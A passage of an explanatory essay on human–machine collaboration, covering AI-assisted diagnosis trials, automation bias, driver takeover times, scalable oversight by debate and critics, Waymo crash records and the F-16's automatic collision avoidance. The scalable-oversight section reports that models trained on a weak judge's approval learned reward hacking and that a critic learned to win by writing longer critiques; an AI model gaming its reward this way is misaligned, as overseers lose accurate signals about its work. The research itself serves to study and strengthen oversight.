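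*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reported a more encouraging result with a different workflow. The trial used the scoring method and case format of the Goh trial, with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, rather than the doctor simply asking the model whatever they liked. The model then wrote a comparison that listed and commented on their points of agreement and disagreement. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for doctors without AI. The preprint gives the model's own score as 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results.

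Neither group's score differed significantly from the model's, but the researchers graded only 30 of the model's answers, too few to show that the scores were equal. The workflow may not have caused all of the improvement, because no group used the model as an ordinary chatbot for comparison and every session began with a live demonstration. The 75% came from doctors' first answers in the group that gave their own opinion first, so that group may have improved partly because they looked at the case a second time.

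The design also had a flaw. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not keep its analysis separate from them. A second opinion that draws on the first is less likely to reveal mistakes in the first. Process engineers have the same problem when an alarm relies on the sensor whose faults it is meant to detect.

People using newer models can still do worse than AI alone. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a preprint since extended with models from 2026, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 American doctors six cases each, based on real requests from general doctors to specialists. The doctors wrote plans for tests, treatment and follow-up, in some cases with help from GPT-5.4. They did better with AI than without it, but leading models alone did better still. Doctors who used the model exchanged fewer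 than two rounds of messages with it on average and left out many of its appropriate recommendations.

However, the doctors had something to add, because their own plans combined with every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them would have scored higher than either the doctors or the model. They missed this benefit mostly because of how they combined the two sets of ideas, and a simple rule might have worked better than their judgment. Wu and colleagues calculated this afterwards, so they did not test whether doctors would follow such a rule or whether it would suit real patients.

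*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show what went wrong in individual decisions. In the study, 46 doctors in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The study doesn't compare the doctors' accuracy with CORA's on the same decisions, but its counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of them, or 87.5%.

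The same counts give the rates in the override condition. CORA was wrong in 92 cases, and the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of them, so h is about 34%. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right, so f is about 10%. Overall, the doctors raised the number of errors from 92 to 128.

The table compares the three trials. Its last column shows how much of the machine's lead over people the combination captured, where 100% would mean matching the machine. The scores themselves cannot be compared between trials.

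| Trial | People alone | Together | Machine alone | Share of lead captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | 47–58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 67–83% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

A changed workflow therefore probably helps, but measuring how much would require a trial that compares it with ordinary use of the same model. The format of the model's advice can also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, found that format had a large effect overall, although neither a plain answer nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a significant improvement.

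People using a machine sometimes do better than the machine alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those using ChatGPT-4o found the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The students with ChatGPT did better than ChatGPT alone. This goes against the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis, because the students were much weaker than the model. But the trial used only three cases, so it is not strong evidence that students would usually improve on the model.

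The benefit also depends on what doctors have to do. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested decisions about patients' care instead of diagnosis. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 doctors scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 but took about two minutes longer per case. The higher scores could be worth the extra time in a clinic but not in an emergency.

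### Robots and physical work

*Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (Gombolay et al., 2015) compared three ways of assigning tasks in teams of two people and a robot that fetched and assembled parts. In the first, one person assigned every task. In the second, that person chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned every task.

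The teams were more efficient when the robot assigned some or all of the tasks than when the person assigned them all. People also preferred to give the robot this authority. Assigning tasks is a computational problem once someone has listed the jobs, how long each takes and which must come first, and a computer can quickly compare many possible schedules. When people assigned the tasks, they tended to give themselves a disproportionate share of the work.

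The experiment is good evidence that workers may accept a machine's authority over a well-defined function. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because it measured efficiency and preferences, not injuries or near misses. A faster schedule could send a worker across the robot's path more often. The robot also had the information it needed to make a schedule, but in a factory a worker may be the only one who knows that a part is missing or that a colleague has a sore back.

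Better scheduling does not mean the robot is better at the physical work. In Mol and colleagues' surface-repair experiment, for example, the robot that worked fastest followed a path the researchers had given it. A worker at the gearbox bench might sensibly let a computer choose the next gearbox and still seat the gasket by hand.

Research on robots that adapt to people faces a more basic shortage of evidence. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 publications in which people helped train robots by correcting or rating their behaviour. Many were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants, and the participants in the larger studies were not representative of the people who would use the robots. Most studies measured how well the robot did its task. A few measured safety effects such as collisions,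 and only one measured whether people felt safe.

In a virtual-reality experiment, Coroiu and colleagues varied how people gave feedback on a robot moving near them. Feedback that people chose to give reflected their sense of safety more accurately than feedback the system requested. A robot that learns from feedback could therefore learn to keep the wrong distance if it asks for feedback at the wrong moments. The finding is useful for training robots, but it does not show whether a person, a robot or the two together would cause the fewest injuries.

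### Average accuracy as evidence about safety

Most of these experiments count how many prepared cases people get right, or score their answers on a scale. Safety depends on how often the system causes serious harm, and a more accurate system may not cause less of it. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, CORA's advice led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones. If each new error did, on average, more than about 4.8 times as much harm as each correction prevented, the advice would have increased total harm despite making the doctors more accurate. The trial used exam questions, so it did not measure these harms.

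Most of the new errors occurred when a cited source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. Doctors who had been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 cases in which no cited source seemed to support CORA. Their average performance therefore greatly overstates how well they guard against errors that look well supported. Sources also helped doctors accept CORA's correct answers, however, so removing them would not clearly be an improvement.

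Wu and colleagues came closer to measuring safety by asking specialists to rate how much harm each action, or failure to act, could do to the patient. Individual AI systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of these errors were failures to recommend something necessary. A supervisor who checks only whether the machine's advice is correct could easily miss what that advice leaves out.

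Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing for the patients could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any of the AI systems. Withholding a machine therefore has risks too, though many patients would have a doctor to treat them instead. The cases came from outpatient care, and the ratings describe harm that could result if someone followed the advice, not harm that occurred.

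Measuring severe failures directly takes far more cases than these trials had. If a system makes no severe errors in 300 independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Comparing two arrangements is even harder. If severe errors occurred in one case in 1,000 when doctors made the final decision and one in 2,000 when the machine did, researchers would need about 47,000 cases for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. The first trial by Goh and colleagues had 244 cases in total. At its typical pace of five cases an hour, 47,000 cases would take about 9,400 hours of doctors' time.

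Studies of everyday use can reach such numbers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), for example, followed more than 100,000 scans. But outcomes in real care have many causes. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes how researchers must choose between results they can clearly attribute to the AI and results that matter more to patients, such as deaths. Researchers could instead give people dangerous cases more often than they occur in practice, which would show more efficiently how people handle them. To estimate the risk, they would still need to know how common such cases are in practice, and people may be more alert when danger is frequent.

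*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports a study in which 42 doctors assessed the same 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Accuracy rose from about 42% to 69% among less senior doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. This is encouraging for patients with unusual conditions, but testing a model on rare diseases can still miss the model's rare failures. A rare disease may appear many times in its training data, and the model may instead fail when someone describes a common disease in an unusual way.

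### What a lead on a benchmark leaves open

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases for comparing machines, sometimes with people included. GPT-4's 92% in the Goh trial came from a small test of this kind. The researchers had left out extremely rare cases, and clinicians had selected and summarised the information, which meant someone had to question the patient, notice a sign such as a swollen ankle and decide that it belonged in the summary. Partly for this reason, Goh and colleagues warned that their result did not justify letting the model diagnose patients without a doctor's oversight.

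Small changes to the cases can also change scores. Wu and colleagues had specialists choose changes to each case that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, and all the models did worse on the changed cases. Irrelevant details may affect doctors too, but the doctors in the trial saw only the original cases, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors or models are affected more.

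The choice of questions also matters. When Chanda and colleagues compared language models with and without CORA's search system, they included only questions for which the system judged that it had found enough evidence. This left 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions, of which a version using GPT-5 answered 93% correctly. On open-ended questions from recent case reports, it answered 80.5% correctly, again after more than half the questions were left out. Scores on the two formats are not directly comparable. A hospital would also need to know what happens to patients whose cases raise questions like the ones the researchers left out.

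This shows that the benchmark covers one function under certain conditions, not that people are the better component. A working system also needs someone or something to collect the information, recognise unsuitable cases, carry out the decision and recover from mistakes. A machine may be best at choosing a diagnosis from a summary and still depend on a nurse to notice that the summary belongs to another patient.

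A person may not be the best check on a machine's answers. Wu and colleagues had language models review one another's recommendations. Teams that mixed models from different companies did better than models from a single company reviewing their own work, probably because the errors of the models in mixed teams overlapped less. But some teams did worse than the best model alone, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

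## Experiments on supervising machines and taking over from them

Doctors who ask a language model for advice still work through each case themselves, but people who supervise a machine often do less. The machine does the job, and the supervisor has to notice when it goes wrong, take control in time, or judge work they could not have done themselves. Bainbridge argued that people get worse at supervising a task once they stop doing it.

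### Watching for something rare

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could watch a screen before starting to miss submarines. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simple test and published the results in 1948. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one small step per second, for two hours. About 12 times every half-hour the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteer had to press a key. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Anyone expecting the double jump could see it easily, so the volunteers missed it because their attention lapsed, not because their eyesight was poor.

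A control-room operator has more to do than Mackworth's volunteers, which may help. But a good machine fails much less often than 24 times an hour, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. This suggests that h, the share of a machine's errors that its supervisor corrects, can fall because the machine makes fewer errors, even if the supervisor is as skilled and rested as before.

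Inagaki (2015), in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Automated Driving*, explains why supervising the car is hard for drivers when it steers and controls its speed while they watch the road. Supervising takes less physical effort than driving but tends to take more mental effort. The driver has to stay alert "just in case" while believing that nothing will happen. If something does, the driver has very little time to work out what is wrong from incomplete information. Some people stop watching altogether, as the safety driver did before the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018.

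### Advice that is usually right

Automation bias can affect even attentive supervisors. Researchers usually test for it by planting bad advice among good. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

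When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly, respectively. The drop overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because part of it comes from losing the help of right ones. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how well the same readers do without suggestions.

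*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides that comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that were not there. Inexperienced readers correctly rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers were correct in 18 readings without the AI and 14 with it, and very experienced readers in 19 both with and without it. The numbers are small, but they show that a false alarm can make a novice do worse than they would alone.

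Experience helped in both studies, though the most experienced mammogram readers still misread more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong. Relying on expert supervisors is also a problem because radiologists gain experience by reading scans themselves. If a machine does most of the reading, the next generation of supervisors may resemble the novices.

People can still be better off with advice than without it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers interpreted X-ray images, saw an AI system's feedback and could then change their minds. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. If those effects stayed the same whatever the machine's error rate, feedback would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time (4.8 ÷ (4.8 + 13.4)). Students lost twice as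 much from incorrect feedback (9.6 points), so their threshold is about 42%.

Students' overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points after the feedback, but their accuracy on images that showed disease fell by 3.4 points. Missing a disease usually does more harm than raising a false alarm, so the feedback may have made their diagnoses less safe despite the higher overall accuracy.

The suggestions in these experiments were wrong much more often than those of a good medical system would be. Someone who sees a wrong suggestion once in several hundred cases has less reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one in every three or four, so the bias could be stronger in practice. But readers in an experiment may also check less carefully than usual, because their mistakes can't harm a patient.

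### Taking over a moving car

A driver using a Level 3 system does not have to watch the road, so the difficulty is resuming driving quickly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long this takes, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from a takeover request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds across 4,556 participants in 520 sets of conditions, and the averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

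Part of this range reflects how soon drivers needed to act. They took 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency, and the slowest group had a 60-second countdown. Takeover time therefore depends on when drivers choose to act as well as how soon they can, so a long average does not necessarily mean that they were struggling.

Comparisons within the same study are better evidence of what slows drivers down. The table gives the average differences Zhang and colleagues found. An asterisk marks those based on five or fewer studies.

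| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual warning* | −1.41 s |

Age had no consistent effect. Holding an object seems to matter more than looking at something else, probably because drivers have to put the object down first.

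Suppose a car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour (36.1 metres per second) requests a takeover because a lorry has stopped in its lane. The average driver takes 2.72 seconds to touch the brake, and the car covers 98 metres in that time. If the driver then brakes at 7.6 metres per second squared, the hard stop assumed in the UN's first driver model, the car needs another 86 metres to stop. The table also includes a driver with a phone and an invented slow driver.

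| Driver | Takeover time | Distance before braking | Distance to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.72 s | 98 m | 184 m |
| Average, plus the delay from a phone | 4.05 s | 146 m | 232 m |
| Slow | 8 s | 289 m | 375 m |

A ten-second warning gives the driver 361 metres before the lorry. That is more than enough for the first two drivers, but the slow one would hit the lorry at about 50 kilometres per hour. A seven-second warning (253 metres) is just enough for the driver with the phone. With a five-second warning (181 metres), even the average driver would hit the lorry at about 26 kilometres per hour unless they steered around it.

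Researchers do use warnings as short as that. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* describes an experiment that used a five-second warning, partly because earlier studies had found this long enough for drivers to begin responding without relying too much on the automation. Drivers took over by pressing a button. Five seconds may well be enough for that, but the experiment doesn't show that it is enough to stop a car.

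Average takeover times are also a poor guide to safety because the drivers who crash are likely to be the slow ones. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, made this point about their own meta-analysis and added that it measured how quickly people took over, not how well. A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and steer into the next lane without checking whether it is empty.

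Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the rest to take over. Researchers often give distracted drivers seven seconds, but some of the studies suggest that this is too short for drivers to understand the situation. Recommended warnings ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, allowing on average about 2.7 seconds for taking over and another 6 seconds as a margin. Liang and colleagues also note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, which makes any exact figure less reliable.

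A driver who sees nothing wrong may treat a very early takeover request as a false alarm, so longer warnings are not always safer. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a warning that adapts to the driver and the road. The car would predict how long the driver needs and add a margin, using cues such as where they are looking and what they are holding. This is sensible, but it works only if the car recognises its limits early enough. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars requested a takeover only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane. The average driver in Zhang and colleagues' analysis needed about five times as long to take over.

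The wording of the request matters too, because it determines what happens if the driver does nothing. Inagaki considers a car that foresees a situation it cannot handle in ten seconds, and applies the levels of automation to four possible messages:

- At level 7, the car announces that it has already switched off its automation. A startled driver may fail to take control.
- At level 6.5, it announces that it is switching off now. Hardly anyone could take over at once.
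- At level 6, it tells the driver to take over in ten seconds or press a button to refuse. If the driver hesitates for too long, nobody is in control.
- At level 5, it asks whether the driver can take over. If the driver does not agree, the car has to keep driving in conditions beyond its abilities.

Treating silence as consent is useful when the machine is taking control but dangerous when it is handing control back. Inagaki suggests the car could start slowing down as soon as it foresees the problem, which gives the driver more time. In the lorry example, suppose the car starts braking at the ten-second warning, at a gentle 2 metres per second squared. It stops after 326 metres, before it reaches the lorry. Whether that is safe depends on the traffic behind.

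### Judging work beyond one's own skill

Even with plenty of time, a person may be unable to tell whether a machine's work is good. Scalable oversight is the attempt to let weaker judges, either people or less capable AI systems, supervise stronger AI. It relies on the idea that checking work can be easier than doing it. For example, a juror who could not analyse a DNA sample may still be able to follow two experts arguing about one.

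In debate, the best-known method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer. In many experiments they assign that answer at random, so trusting the consultant is no better than tossing a coin.

Early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge could not read, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer. When a single consultant replaced the debaters, judges did worse as the consultant became stronger, because they agreed with it more often. Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weak AI models as judges that same year. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the benefit in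 Khan's experiment may have come from learning what the text said, which would not help a supervisor who can see all the evidence but cannot understand it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Without any text being hidden from them, the participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). After a conversation with a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

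*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where people's accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with a consultant. Both studies suggest that hearing the other side protects people from a persuasive but wrong adviser. But a judge who is right 57.6% of the time would be a weak check on a machine that is usually right.

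Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this may have been chance (p = 0.068), and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that replaced its human judges with cheaper AI ones could therefore lose the benefit of debate, or even do worse than it would without debate.

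People also rarely supervise a consultant that is wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that the model was right most of the time but not always. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, with 55% accuracy, then again after questioning GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers chose the material so that the model's own answers were right on three of each person's four questions.

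After talking to the model, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. The counts allow an estimate of the rates in the override condition. People corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers (h, about 38%) and ended up with a wrong answer in about 18% of the cases it had got right (f). In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. People could therefore correct some of the model's errors by questioning it, but not enough to make up for the right answers they rejected.

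Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall, and their stated confidence predicted their accuracy less well. The arguments seem to have made people more sceptical of the model in general. This scepticism would be useful if missed errors did much more harm than false overrides, as in the stop-button example. In the second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

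An AI critic that points out faults is a simpler form of help than a debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models solve programming and logic problems while weaker models judged whether the solutions were correct. In three of five pairings, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when a critic helped, while the judge rejected about the same share of correct ones. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

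The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where the critic did not help, the two were about equally good at this, and the judges checked much less once they had a critique to read. This drop in checking resembles automation bias, except that the judge was also a machine. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The rule would also be hard to apply where oversight matters most, because testing whether the critic is better than the judge requires cases with known answers.

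Training tests a judge harder than a single evaluation does, because a model that learns from the judge's approval may learn to win approval without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when training used the known answers instead of a judge. Avoiding the later collapse in accuracy probably matters more than the higher peak, because someone without known answers could not tell when to stop training.

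In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they note that the limit could also cut off a useful explanation. Adding a critic therefore does not guarantee that the judge reaches the right answer, since the critic also learns whatever persuades the judge.

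People have weaknesses of this kind too. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than human experts. Debate can still work if true answers are reliably easier to defend than false ones, and this finding does not rule that out. But judges who go by how convincing an argument feels will be a poor check on a system that can make almost anything convincing. They are safer if they can verify a specific claim, for instance by running a program on an input that the critic says will break it.

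### What helps supervisors

Mackworth also tested remedies for the decline. Half-hour breaks largely prevented it, and so did telling watchers whether they had caught each jump. Breaks are easy to arrange, but in real work there is often nobody who can tell watchers what they missed.

Inserted test cases avoid this problem, since whoever plants an error knows the answer. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with common targets and feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards, while several other ways of reducing missed targets failed. The practice made people more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one, so it also leads to some extra false alarms. Another limitation is that designers can insert only the kinds of error they have thought of.

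Another remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this along with other ways of making people stop and think. As a group, these measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though people disliked the most effective ones. But wrong feedback still lowered the accuracy of readers in the X-ray experiment, who had answered first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who gave their own opinion first scored no higher than those who saw the model's first.

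Measures that leave the work itself unchanged have helped less. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) varied how much explanation radiologists received with an AI system's suggestions, and in a second study tried to influence their attitude to AI beforehand. Neither did much to stop them following wrong suggestions. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. Recchia and colleagues offered some participants a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model proved useful, and found no significant effect on accuracy.

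Training seems to work better when it includes failures. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated process plant, Elin Bahner and colleagues let some of their 24 participants experience the automation's mistakes during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Drivers also benefit from practice. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, they took over one second faster the second time, and a car at 130 kilometres per hour travels 36 metres in that second. But the second takeover usually came soon after the first, whereas a driver on the road might go months between takeovers.

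Several supervisors can also do better than one if they judge separately. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Discussing the debates in groups did not improve individual answers, of which 63.0% were correct before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A hospital could use such a vote for a difficult scan, but there would be no time for one when a driver has four seconds to respond.

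## Records of systems in everyday use

Experiments are usually short, and participants know they are being tested. Records from daily work can cover millions of cases and real injuries. But the people who use a machine are seldom chosen at random, and whoever keeps the records often has an interest in the result. How far to trust a record therefore depends on its comparison group, who collected it and what it leaves out.

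### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Worst result of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
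| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. If the human rate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, the interval is about 79% to 85%, based on about 183 Waymo crashes. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and any serious doubt has to be about how Waymo and human drivers were compared.

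Waymo counts its own crashes from reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator, and it takes human crash rates from police and mileage records. It does the analysis itself, but anyone can download the data and repeat it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) described the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. The human figures cover passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road and give more weight to areas where Waymo drives more. Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

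The reduction in each city depends heavily on the human crash rate. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human rate is much higher in San Francisco (6.71) than in Phoenix (1.95). Waymo's rate is therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix. Perhaps the cars handle crowded streets almost as well as quiet ones. But reporting habits may also differ between places, as Waymo acknowledges, so the city figures are less reliable than the total.

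The comparison group is everyone who drives in these areas, which is an easier standard than the UN's "competent and careful" driver. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover. If their injury crash rate were half the average, Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 64%. It would disappear only if their rate were below about a fifth of the average.

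Newer cars do not explain much of the difference either. In a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

The type of crash makes a larger difference. In collisions with other vehicles at junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where average drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear collisions they had 88 where average drivers would have had 169, and those 88 are almost half of all their injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the totals do not show how often another driver failed to stop or how often a Waymo car braked needlessly. But since front-to-rear crashes still fell by 48%, any needless braking did not cancel out the benefit.

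Hawkins, a journalist at The Verge, reported after an earlier update that some safety advocates considered Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo's own description of its method confirms that several things are missing:

- The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.
- None of the cities has much snow, and the human figures do not allow for the time of day.
- A crash counts only if something hit the Waymo car, or the car hit something. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a lamp post, the crash does not count. Police records treat human drivers in the same way.
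- A car that blocks a street without causing a crash does not appear at all.
- Waymo does not report deaths separately. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over the whole distance, too few for a useful comparison.

To estimate the effect on deaths, Waymo simulated its system in fatal crashes that had already happened in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but the simulation covers only the kinds of crash that human drivers have.

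*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a partial check that does not rely on mileage. It compares the mix of crash types, such as turning and rear-end crashes, between human drivers and the driverless cars of every company that reports to the regulator. Its results are consistent with Waymo's findings about which types fell most. But the mix does not show how many crashes occurred, so a company could have the same mix as Waymo and crash ten times as often.

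In unusual or difficult situations, a Waymo car can also contact a remote employee, who gives it more information about its surroundings. Waymo says this help is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely, and that an outside audit found its cars to be autonomous by the industry's standards.

That may settle what to call the cars, but the crash figures come from cars with remote staff available, so they do not show how often the cars would crash or get stuck without that help. Remote staff interpret scenes that the car's software has trouble interpreting, which is a different task from braking in half a second. Their help also depends on someone being free to answer, and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed that it can run short when many cars need it at once.

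### A fighter jet that overrules its pilot

Unlike Waymo, which removed the driver, the US Air Force kept the pilot in the F-16 fighter and gave the aircraft control for a few seconds of the flight. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to such crashes.

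The Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. According to *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014), the computer combines the jet's position and velocity with a digital terrain map to determine whether the jet is about to hit the ground. If so, the computer rolls the jet upright and pulls it up.

Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so they would hate a system that pulled up whenever the ground was near. The developers therefore ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, so the system waits until very late to take over. In one of its first saves, it took over from a pilot who was diving steeply to fire at a ground target. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes an account that it "kicked on at the very last possible second".

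Waiting reduces false alarms because a pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so by then. Like automatic braking, the system can wait because it does not need to leave time for a person to react. The system also protects an unconscious pilot, who could not respond to a warning.

Popular Science reports two cases in which pilots passed out over a training range in Nevada. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. A jet losing 1,000 feet a second would have hit the ground within three to four seconds. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

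According to Defence Blog, the pilot can override the manoeuvre but does not have to approve it. Treating silence as consent is sensible here, because a pilot who knows exactly where the ground is can refuse, and one who has passed out is still protected.

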